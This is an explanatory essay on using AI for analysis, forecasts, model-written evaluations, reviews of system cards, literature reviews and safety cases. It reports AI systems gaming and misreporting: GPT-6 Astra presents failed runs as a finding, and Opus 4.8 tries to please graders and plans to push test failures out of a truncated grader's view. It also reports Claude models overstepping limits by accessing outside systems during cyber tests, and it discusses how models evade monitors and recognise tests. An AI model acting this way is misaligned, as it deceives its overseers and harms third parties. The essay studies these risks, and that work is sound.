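*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams made up entirely of AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

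Teams gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for one agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more capable model didn't always mean a larger gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

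The researchers found signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

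Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had to approve each part and were told to consider the whole system's safety. A group chat partly helped two models on the sepsis task but was otherwise unreliable. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager agent write a safety specification for everyone. Without the specification, a safety lead helped only some models.

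In one of the unsuccessful arrangements, which looked a lot like ordinary dissent, coding agents had to report any safety concern to the manager agent, which would then decide what to do. It may have failed because so few agents tested the whole program that few had anything to report. The safety lead was required to look for problems and also had the power to act on them, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

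All the agents were Claude models, and no people took part. The safety score also rewarded caution regardless of its downsides, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better decision. The results are still a reason to doubt that adding more machine reviewers will help if none of them is responsible for the outcome.

### What a machine dissenter can and can't do

Human dissent was most useful when the dissenter knew something others didn't, believed the objection, could reach the decision-maker and spoke while the decision was still open. The last condition is the easiest for a machine to meet, because a manager can have a model look for problems before anyone writes a recommendation. If the manager hasn't revealed a preference, the model also has less to agree with.

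A machine critic that reads only the finished briefing can find contradictions but will struggle to find omissions. For that it needs the original documents, and preferably some that the drafting model didn't see. A machine can also help without any facts of its own, as GPT-5 did in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues. A model that asks each analyst what the briefing left out may be more useful than one that writes ten objections to it.

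Belief is harder to supply, but a track record could partly replace it. The organisation would ask the model for a verdict on every plan, without telling it to object, and count how often its objections turned out to be right. If seven of its last ten objections had exposed a real flaw, a manager would have good reason to read the next one, even if the model doesn't believe it. Building that record takes time, and nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have worked. Planting known flaws in test documents would help.

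A machine can't give itself access to the decision-maker. The organisation could require a named person to answer each serious objection before a plan goes ahead, and set the software to raise unanswered ones again a week later. Better still, an analyst could check the machine's objection and, if convinced, put it to the manager as their own. Lee and colleagues found that people dismissed a person's objection when a machine delivered it. Having a convinced analyst deliver the machine's objection looks more promising, though none of these experiments tried it.

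## When is the machine's briefing better than the analysts'?

An analyst who finds a machine's objection convincing still has to be willing to tell the manager, and many employees aren't. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85 per cent of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason (30 per cent) was fear that others would label them or think badly of them. A quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. In a US survey described by James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison in 2010, 42 per cent of people spoke up sometimes but held back when they had nothing to gain or something to lose. Respondents gave futility as a reason more often than fear.

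Silence like this reduces what a manager loses by switching to a machine. The earlier analyst objected to 12 of the 20 flawed plans in every 100 and to 8 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw fell from 20 to 10 per cent when the analyst raised no objection. If the analyst voices only a third of those objections, a plan that draws none still has a 17 per cent chance of being flawed. Replacing this analyst with a machine that never objects would then lose the manager 4 useful warnings instead of 12.

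The interviews probably overstate the problem, though. Someone who held back once in ten years counts towards the 85 per cent, and the concerns included pay and colleagues' competence as well as the company's decisions. A manager may also get a frank answer by asking a quiet analyst directly, which is cheaper than replacing the analyst.

### Stock analysts who stay close to the crowd

Stock analysts publish dated forecasts, so researchers can check how often they disagree and whether they are right. Brad Barber and colleagues found that in mid-2000, shortly after the peak of the dot-com boom, 74 per cent of analysts' recommendations were to buy and 2 per cent were to sell. In 2010 three McKinsey consultants reported that over 25 years analysts had typically forecast earnings growth of 10 to 12 per cent a year, but actual growth was about 6 per cent.

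Career incentives help explain this. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts. Hong and Kubik later found that analysts who were more optimistic than their peers were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati concluded in 2006 that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus rather than herd.

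Many of these analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they covered. A company's own analysts don't face that pressure, but they do face pressure from a boss with a favourite project. The case for replacing them with a machine is strongest when they all agree. It is weaker when a few dissent, because Michael Clement and Senyo Tse found in 2005 that bold forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that moved towards the consensus. A machine also might not end the herding, since different models make many of the same errors, and ChatGPT made managers more optimistic in the Nvidia experiment.

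### When dissent costs an analyst's job

Some analysts face worse than a missed promotion. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) is a first-hand account of US intelligence under the second Trump administration by Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst. She was working at the White House in January 2025 when it asked the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the intelligence agencies, whether Venezuela's government had directed a gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The council concluded that the government had not. According to Curlee, an aide to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. The chair refused, and Gabbard had him escorted out of the building.

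Curlee also describes Gabbard revoking 37 security clearances in August 2025 and the CIA retracting 19 finished reports. One of the clearances belonged to Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years. In *Purged by Tweet*, Hannah (2026) says he received no warning or explanation, and thinks the purpose was to frighten those still serving into silence.

The administration says its aim is the opposite. PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* reports that Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The office said it had dismissed the acting chair and a deputy for opposing Trump, but gave no examples. CIA director Ratcliffe said the 19 reports did not meet standards of objectivity. Curlee disputes that, but accepts that Ratcliffe's review of a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference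 found real problems, including the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections.

Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, although one official said it had resumed work on some of them in recent months. Two former officials and a current one said some analysts now avoid writing anything that contradicts the White House's views. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official in the intelligence director's office said the council's output was close to its historic trend. Most of the sources are anonymous. Curlee, who says the administration fired her for being transgender, is also quoted in the Reuters report, so her account and the report aren't fully independent.

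Threats like these wouldn't work on a language model, but a model is easier to instruct than an analyst. Curlee, a junior analyst in Baghdad in 2005, recalls that a general sat down at her laptop before a call with the president and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. She printed the altered version. The change was embarrassing to make, and it left a witness who could describe it twenty years later. An official who wants a more agreeable machine-written briefing can change the instruction or remove a few reports from the files the model searches, without involving an analyst who might refuse or resign.

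A machine's briefing could be harder to influence if someone outside the chain of command ran the machine. A congressional committee with the same evidence could also ask its own model the same question and compare the answers. The agency could log every instruction to the machine, which would make tampering easier to prove than spoken pressure on an analyst. Without such arrangements, replacing frightened analysts with a machine mostly gives more control to the people who intimidated them.

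### Formulas against experts

The argument that machines are more accurate than experts is much older than language models. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones, which combine the facts about a case by a fixed rule. The predictions concerned health and human behaviour, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The rules were clearly better in 63 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. They kept their advantage over experienced experts, and it was larger when the experts had interviewed the person.

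A rule's main advantage is consistency. Suppose an expert weighs the facts exactly as the best rule would, but their judgement also varies from day to day with mood, fatigue and memory of the last case. Suppose also that the rule's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the daily variation is unrelated to those errors and has a standard deviation of 5. The expert's errors then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, which is 12 per cent larger than the rule's.

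The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research in the 1950s, also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An analyst who has noticed that a supplier's finance director no longer returns calls may have found a similar exception. But experts tend to see too many exceptions and overrule good formulas.

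A language model isn't this kind of rule, because the same facts in different words can produce a different answer, and usually nobody has fitted the model to the outcomes of the decisions it now informs. Grove's results support using a tested formula where one exists, but they don't show whether a language model predicts as well as skilled people.

### Forecasting at the end of 2026

That evidence has changed quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI forecasting systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores, where zero means a draw and a negative number means the professionals won.

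| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for a team of the ten best bots, so a manager's choice of machine matters a great deal.

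A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems.

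Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies a good price will look accurate even though it adds no information. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, reliably beat the price they were given. That weakens the claims for both Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

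Good Judgment's example of humans outperforming AI is less convincing. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and an AI system's was briefly below 90. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecaster who gives 92 per cent to something that then happens hasn't made a mistake, and one meeting isn't enough to show who is better calibrated.

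Top AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. Most companies don't employ superforecasters, so a good system may well beat their analysts. An ordinary chatbot may not do as well, because the leading systems, which cost more to use, run many searches and combine several forecasts.

### Analysis without a scoreboard

Most briefings contain more than a probability. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement.

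One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have been particularly bad in a briefing. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have learned something false about the models that the data appeared to support.

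Newer models haven't yet reached the standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met it, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. That finding comes from one small organisation, and a draft that fails the standard can still save an analyst a day. Models are improving fast at other paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance projects on which the best AI system matched a professional had risen from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. Those projects are mostly in fields like animation and architecture, though, so they provide little evidence about briefings.

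The remaining weaknesses may be harder for a reviewer to find. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the latest models still fall well behind people on parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors or invented facts. Reviewers can easily check whether a quotation is invented, but they can spot a badly designed comparison only if they could have designed a better one.

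### Does adding a person help?

Pairing an analyst with a machine may not improve on the better of the two. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone where people were better than the AI, and lowered it by 0.54 relative to the AI alone where the AI was better.

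Most of these experiments predate capable chatbots, so their averages describe older systems. The pattern could matter more now, because AI outperforms people on more tasks than it did then. It is consistent with the more recent trial in which doctors improved with AI but were not clearly better than the AI alone.

People in such experiments usually see the same case as the machine and decide whether to accept its answer. An analyst who has visited the factory, however, may know things the machine doesn't. In 2024, Sean Cao and colleagues reported that their AI stock analyst predicted returns better than most human analysts. The humans still did better when institutional knowledge was crucial, as with companies in financial distress, and combining their forecasts with the machine's substantially reduced extreme errors.

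Extreme errors can matter more than the average. Suppose analysts make 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and a machine makes only 6. If each mistake costs $10,000, the machine saves $40,000. But suppose one of the machine's mistakes occasionally costs $200,000, which is $190,000 more than usual, and the analysts would have caught it. The saving disappears if this happens more than about once in 475 decisions. At that rate, a trial on 100 past cases has about an 81 per cent chance of containing no such mistake. The company would then see 40 per cent fewer errors and conclude, reasonably but perhaps wrongly, that it could do without the analysts.

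### Questions nobody had time for

Often there is no analyst's briefing to compare with the machine's. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, work that few companies would pay an analyst to do.

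Suppose a company has 200 suppliers and only enough analysts to examine 20, and 10 of the other 180 are in trouble. A machine reads the accounts of all 180 and flags 8 of those 10, along with 17 of the 170 healthy ones. The analysts receive 25 names, and about a third of them are suppliers in trouble, compared with about one in 18 if they had picked from the 180 at random. The machine misses two troubled suppliers, but the analysts would not have examined those without it either.

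The benefit shrinks if people become less watchful. A purchasing manager who used to regard the 180 as unexamined may now regard 155 of them as safe, and stop asking about late deliveries. Analysts who had no time to answer a question usually have no time to check the machine's answer either.

More answers also don't help a manager who asks the wrong question, for example by asking when an acquisition will close instead of whether to make it. De Neufville himself thinks a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. He expects AI to help by exploring many alternatives with little effort. It probably can, but only if the manager wants alternatives, and one who has already decided on the acquisition will mostly ask about the price.

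### Decisions to leave to the machine

The machine alone is the better choice for decisions that a company makes often, using facts already in its records, when the results come back quickly and no single mistake costs much. For example, a retailer that orders stock for 400 shops every week faces the same question each time. Within a few months it can compare the machine's orders with its planners', shop by shop, and if the machine orders too much yoghurt for one shop, the retailer loses only the surplus. For some of these decisions, a simple formula will do as well as a language model and be easier to check.

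A machine also makes sense for a first look at things nobody would otherwise examine, as long as people don't assume that whatever it doesn't flag is safe. It may also suit short-term forecasts, if the company has tested that particular system on questions like the ones the company needs answered.

Buying a competitor meets almost none of these conditions. A company may do it twice in a decade, the important facts may be known only to engineers who are thinking of leaving, and the result takes years to appear. A machine could still write a better briefing than a timid or overworked analyst, but the manager would have too few past acquisitions to tell, and a single bad acquisition could cost more than all the analysts' salaries.

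## What happens when AI laboratories let models write evaluations and literature reviews?

Releasing an AI model is more like buying a competitor than restocking a shop. A laboratory does it only a few times a year, a bad decision could cost far more than the testing did, and the harm may take months to appear. The people who approve a release depend on evaluations, and models now do much of the work of producing them.

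To evaluate an AI model, someone writes questions or scenarios, runs the model on them, grades its responses, analyses the grades and writes up the result. In a model-written evaluation, an AI model writes the questions, grades the responses or analyses the grades.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model gives in to insistent users. A researcher writes 500 questions with known answers, and a program asks the model each one and objects when it answers correctly. A grader marks whether the model kept its answer. The researcher checks that the low marks reflect sycophancy rather than, for example, a fault that cut some answers short, and then reports a percentage. A mistake at any step changes that percentage, which may be all the decision-maker sees.

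### The first model-written tests

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For the simplest tests, they described a trait to a model and asked it for statements that someone with that trait would agree or disagree with. A second model then filtered out the poor ones. More complicated tests took several rounds of writing and filtering.

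The models wrote 154 sets of test questions. Paid raters judged the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the intended answers, sometimes more than for similar sets written by people. The tests also showed for the first time that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them.

The raters checked statements one at a time, so a thousand versions of the same idea could all pass. Many of the tests also asked a model what it would do, which may differ from what it does. A colleague helping to design the tests would probably have raised that objection, but a rater checking single statements had no occasion to.

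### Who does each step now

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a review of its training and a check on the write-up. Together, these three cover all five steps.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Questions | People wrote most of about 1,300 scenario descriptions, and a model improvises the details |
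| Run | Two Claude models act as investigators, playing users and simulating tools in about 2,600 sessions |
| Grading | A separate judge model scores each session on several dozen qualities |
| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.7 summarises several hundred thousand training transcripts and rates how worrying each summary is, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts |
| Write-up | Claude Mythos Preview compares a near-final draft with internal discussions, and staff respond |

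People could not do the analysis at this scale, because reading 300,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 14 years. The automated review found that in about one training episode in 1,000, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would please a grader, even when that departed from the task's purpose. Someone who read 500 transcripts at random would have had a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such case.

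However, the review works by summarising summaries, the same process that gradually lost the backup warning in the pilot test described earlier. Researchers can go back to a transcript if its summary looks odd, but they have little reason to open one whose summary looks dull. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that experts read hundreds of transcripts, while the targeted tests alone generated tens of thousands. The value of that expert reading depends heavily on how a person or model chose which transcripts they read.

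Simulated scenarios can also look less realistic than real ones. Opus 4.8 consistently rated real transcripts from inside Anthropic as more realistic than test transcripts, except for one narrow group of tests. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. When Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, deception rose slightly more than it had in earlier models. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a blog post on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic calling the overall effect modest.

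Machine graders have blind spots that a model can find. In one session, a grader that saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the record kept reporting that Opus 4.8's tests were failing. The model concluded that the grader was wrong and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. A person who had followed the whole session would probably have objected. Anthropic's monitoring, which is also automated, caught the plan.

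### When the model repairs its own test

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems in a hurry. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use such work to influence its own evaluation.

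The company thought the risk was small because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. Critics called this reasoning circular, because the search for evidence relied partly on tools that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair.

The charge of circularity applies more to the second reason than to the first, which is a belief about Anthropic's training methods in general. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned before anyone tests it, and that sound tests would expose such a model 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent. If a misaligned model could have hidden every sign, the chance stays at 2 per cent after a clean result. At worst, then,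 the circularity leaves the estimated risk where it was before testing, and the decision rests on the belief about training that the tests were supposed to check.

Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common problem than sabotage. When GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low in Epoch AI's test, it reported the missing answers as a finding. The same mistake in a safety evaluation could make a dangerous model look incapable. Anthropic warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A colleague with enough time would probably have asked why a fix had changed the score. But people in a hurry also approve each other's code without reading it closely, so the deadline may have reduced dissent here more than the use of AI did.

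### A model reviews the write-up

In April 2026 Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft that staff had written about another model, Opus 4.7. The draft was the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos Preview could also read relevant internal Slack discussions, and staff asked it whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns.

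Mythos Preview answered that the section "is a fair summary" and disclosed the three issues that had received the most internal attention. It added that some of the opening bullet points were "milder" than the detailed sections, or than the language the researchers used while working. It also wrote that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure", would have liked longer to resolve some open questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic printed the answer in full and, according to allthings.how, broadly agreed with it.

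The remark about milder bullet points is useful because it shows where doubt was being lost before it reached the reader. NASA's managers had nobody to compare McCormack's summary with the engineers' slides and tell them what was missing.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that staff asked whether the draft matched their internal discussions, not whether it was true. If everyone at Anthropic had overlooked a problem, a draft that omitted it would still match. He also doubts that the wording of the request gave the model full permission to be blunt.

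Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks that companies should use this method more. Outsiders can't see the Slack messages, but they may find it easier to believe that a company reported a model's answer honestly than that its staff judged a messy question without bias. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that he would like to see what happens when someone makes the summary unreasonable. Without that test, readers can't tell whether a draft passed review because it was accurate or because the model was lenient. Staff could easily run the test by deleting one serious concern from each of twenty drafts and counting how many of the omissions the model notices.

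The next review gave another reason for such a test. When Mythos Preview began checking the Opus 4.8 card, it found its own earlier review and produced a very similar one instead of starting from scratch. Staff then told it to avoid discussions of previous reviews. People also anchor on last year's report, but a human reviewer who submitted nearly the same text would be expected to explain why.

With that instruction, the model made a more specific objection. The draft concluded that Opus 4.8's speculation about graders hadn't affected its outward behaviour, although no evaluation specifically tested whether it was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of this. It included the objection in the published card but didn't add the missing test before the card came out.

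In September Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It called the draft accurate but had reservations about the selection of material. For example, the draft described one incident in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate, and its list of gaps in the automated audit left out some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident. It said the main gap was a limit of all behavioural testing, because some behaviours are too rare to measure well in any feasible number of sessions.

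Readers of that card can see an objection and the reply side by side, which most managers can't do with a briefing. However, Anthropic later reported that the reviewer, Mythos 5, did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. A company would want to know about such a weakness before choosing a person as a reviewer, though the review may still be sound, since the tests didn't involve reviewing documents.

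### The incident that a search missed

Anthropic discovered this while investigating four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It disclosed three of them on July 30, 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which a model runs the search itself over many steps.

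The original scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had not taken part in the scan. When staff scanned the missing set, they found a fourth incident, from January.

This looks like an error of scope. The January transcript was outside the set, and a scan found the incident once someone had added it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a model read the transcript and wrongly cleared it. A second reader of the 141,000 transcripts would have missed it too. A colleague might have asked how anyone knew that the set was complete, but people often forget that question too, and a long list of results doesn't prompt them to ask it. Preparing the files for an outsider made staff look at what they had.

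Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a search that catches only 80 per cent of incidents would still find all four 41 per cent of the time.

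The July report also contained a human error of judgement. Anthropic had written that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which is what the models had written in their reasoning. It now thinks this reasoning was biased, because there was considerable evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic regrets treating the models' statements as enough to establish what they believed.

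Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, made much the same mistake when tested on the three incidents from the July report. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The code-checking models in *Trusting the Tool* were similarly susceptible to false reassurance.

Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without the preceding text. This is a good reason to give reviewers the evidence before the author's explanation of it. The same probably applies to people, since Anthropic's staff had also read the explanation.

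None of the company's pre-release tests predicted behaviour this serious. None included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. People wrote most of the scenarios in the automated audit, so machine-written questions alone can't explain the gap.

### Graders that favour their own work

A Claude model that grades another Claude model may, in a loose sense, be grading its own work. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared the choices of model judges with those of people. GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and an early Claude model's answers won about 25 points more often when it judged them itself. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether models favor their own answers.

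A model may rate its own answers above others because they are better. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were also more inclined than weaker ones to prefer them. Overall accuracy can hide this bias, since strong models are wrong less often.

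Models seem to favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models trained to recognise their own text better also favoured it more.

Anthropic tests for favouritism by telling a grader that Claude wrote the transcript it is grading. hugobowne's *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, puts the effect at less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The smaller Haiku 4.5 favoured Claude more. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently when told that Claude was the author.

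Mowshowitz thinks this method no longer works, because Claude can recognise its own writing however it is labelled. If he is right, a grader could favour Claude equally with and without the label, and the test would show no bias. He would rather give the grader real transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, then compare its marks with those of a different judge. That would be a better test, provided the other judge doesn't share the bias. Even models from different companies make many of the same errors, so having people mark a sample would help.

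A small bias matters more for some uses than others. If a grader gives every Claude model an extra 0.2 points, comparisons between Claude models are unaffected, but the extra points could decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold or looks safer than a competitor's. Someone at the competing company would contest that last comparison, but a colleague at Anthropic might not, because they also have reasons to like the result.

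### Literature reviews

A laboratory might also ask a model to review what others have published, for example before deciding whether to test for a danger. The best-known error in such reviews is the invented reference. In 2025 Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six reviews on mental disorders. Of its 176 citations, 35 (20 per cent) referred to works that don't exist. The rate was 6 per cent for major depression but 28 and 29 per cent for two less-studied disorders, where a reader is less likely to know the real works.

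A real reference may still not support the sentence it is attached to. In a study published in 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues used a model to check medical answers from several models against the sources cited in those answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements had no support in the cited source. The checking model agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

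Human authors don't set a very high standard for citing sources accurately. A 2025 analysis by Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled studies of medical journals and found that about 17 per cent of quotations misrepresented the work they cited. The figures for models and journals come from different kinds of text, so they can't establish how much worse the models were. The journal figure does suggest that peer reviewers and co-authors let many such errors through. Readers have to open the source to contest an error, and few do that when a claim sounds right.

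A machine can beat people at finding studies. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system they had built from language models to carry out systematic reviews, which try to find and combine every relevant study. It kept 96.7 per cent of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7 per cent for human reviewers, and was about as good at excluding irrelevant ones. It redid 12 reviews by Cochrane, a respected medical research organisation, in two days. In a typical review it found two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. Adding these studies made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

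Those results depend on the method as well as the model. A systematic review has written rules for which studies to include, and otto-SR applied them to thousands of search results. Someone who types "summarise the evidence" into a chatbot gives it no such rules, and it may stop searching once it has enough for a fluent answer.

That could be a particular problem for studies that contradict the main view. Andres Algaba and colleagues asked models to suggest missing references in existing papers, and the suggestions favoured highly cited work even more than the original references did. Contrary results are often newer or less well known, so a model with this bias might leave them out. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't count omitted contrary studies, and direct measurements seem to be scarce. Models can find disagreements if someone asks for them. In 2024 Michael Skarlinski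 and colleagues used a system to look for published findings that contradicted claims in biology papers. It reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70 per cent of those they checked.

Experts sometimes prefer a machine-written review to one by another expert. Akari Asai and colleagues built OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers before it answers. When scientists compared its answers to research questions with those of other experts, they preferred OpenScholar working with GPT-4o 70 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o without that search only 32 per cent of the time. OpenScholar's advantage came largely from covering more material. This is useful, but readers can see what an answer covers much more easily than what it leaves out.

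GPT-4o was old by the end of 2026, and current models with good search tools probably invent far fewer references, but people can still miss the ones that remain. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Several expert reviewers would normally have read each paper. Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the titles, and software can now do that automatically.

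A missing contrary study is harder to check for, because the review doesn't give its title. An expert on the subject may remember the study or have written it, and would probably object to its absence. But a laboratory that uses a model to save experts' time may never send them the review.

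## What happens when models draft or review safety cases?

Leaving a study out of a review does the most damage when a safety case relies on that review. A safety case is the argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in Britain have produced safety cases for decades for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless forklifts in a warehouse where people also work. Its safety case would contain a claim (the forklifts won't injure anyone on foot), an argument (they detect people and stop in time) and evidence (such as 2,000 trials in which a forklift met a person and stopped). A good case also includes reasons for doubt. Even after 2,000 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 670 encounters, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. And if everyone in the trials was standing up, the trials are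 poor evidence that a forklift would stop for someone kneeling to pick up a dropped box.

Anyone who knows some statistics could raise the doubt about the number of trials. The doubt about kneeling would probably have to come from someone who has worked in a warehouse, because nothing in the document suggests it. The authors may not look for such a person. Their employer has asked them to show that the forklifts are safe, so they look for evidence of that. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned about this bias in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. If the authors don't do that, someone else needs to argue against the case.

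Safety cases for AI models need the same parts. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never tried to during the company's internal use, and that the developers would have detected any reasoning about subversion.

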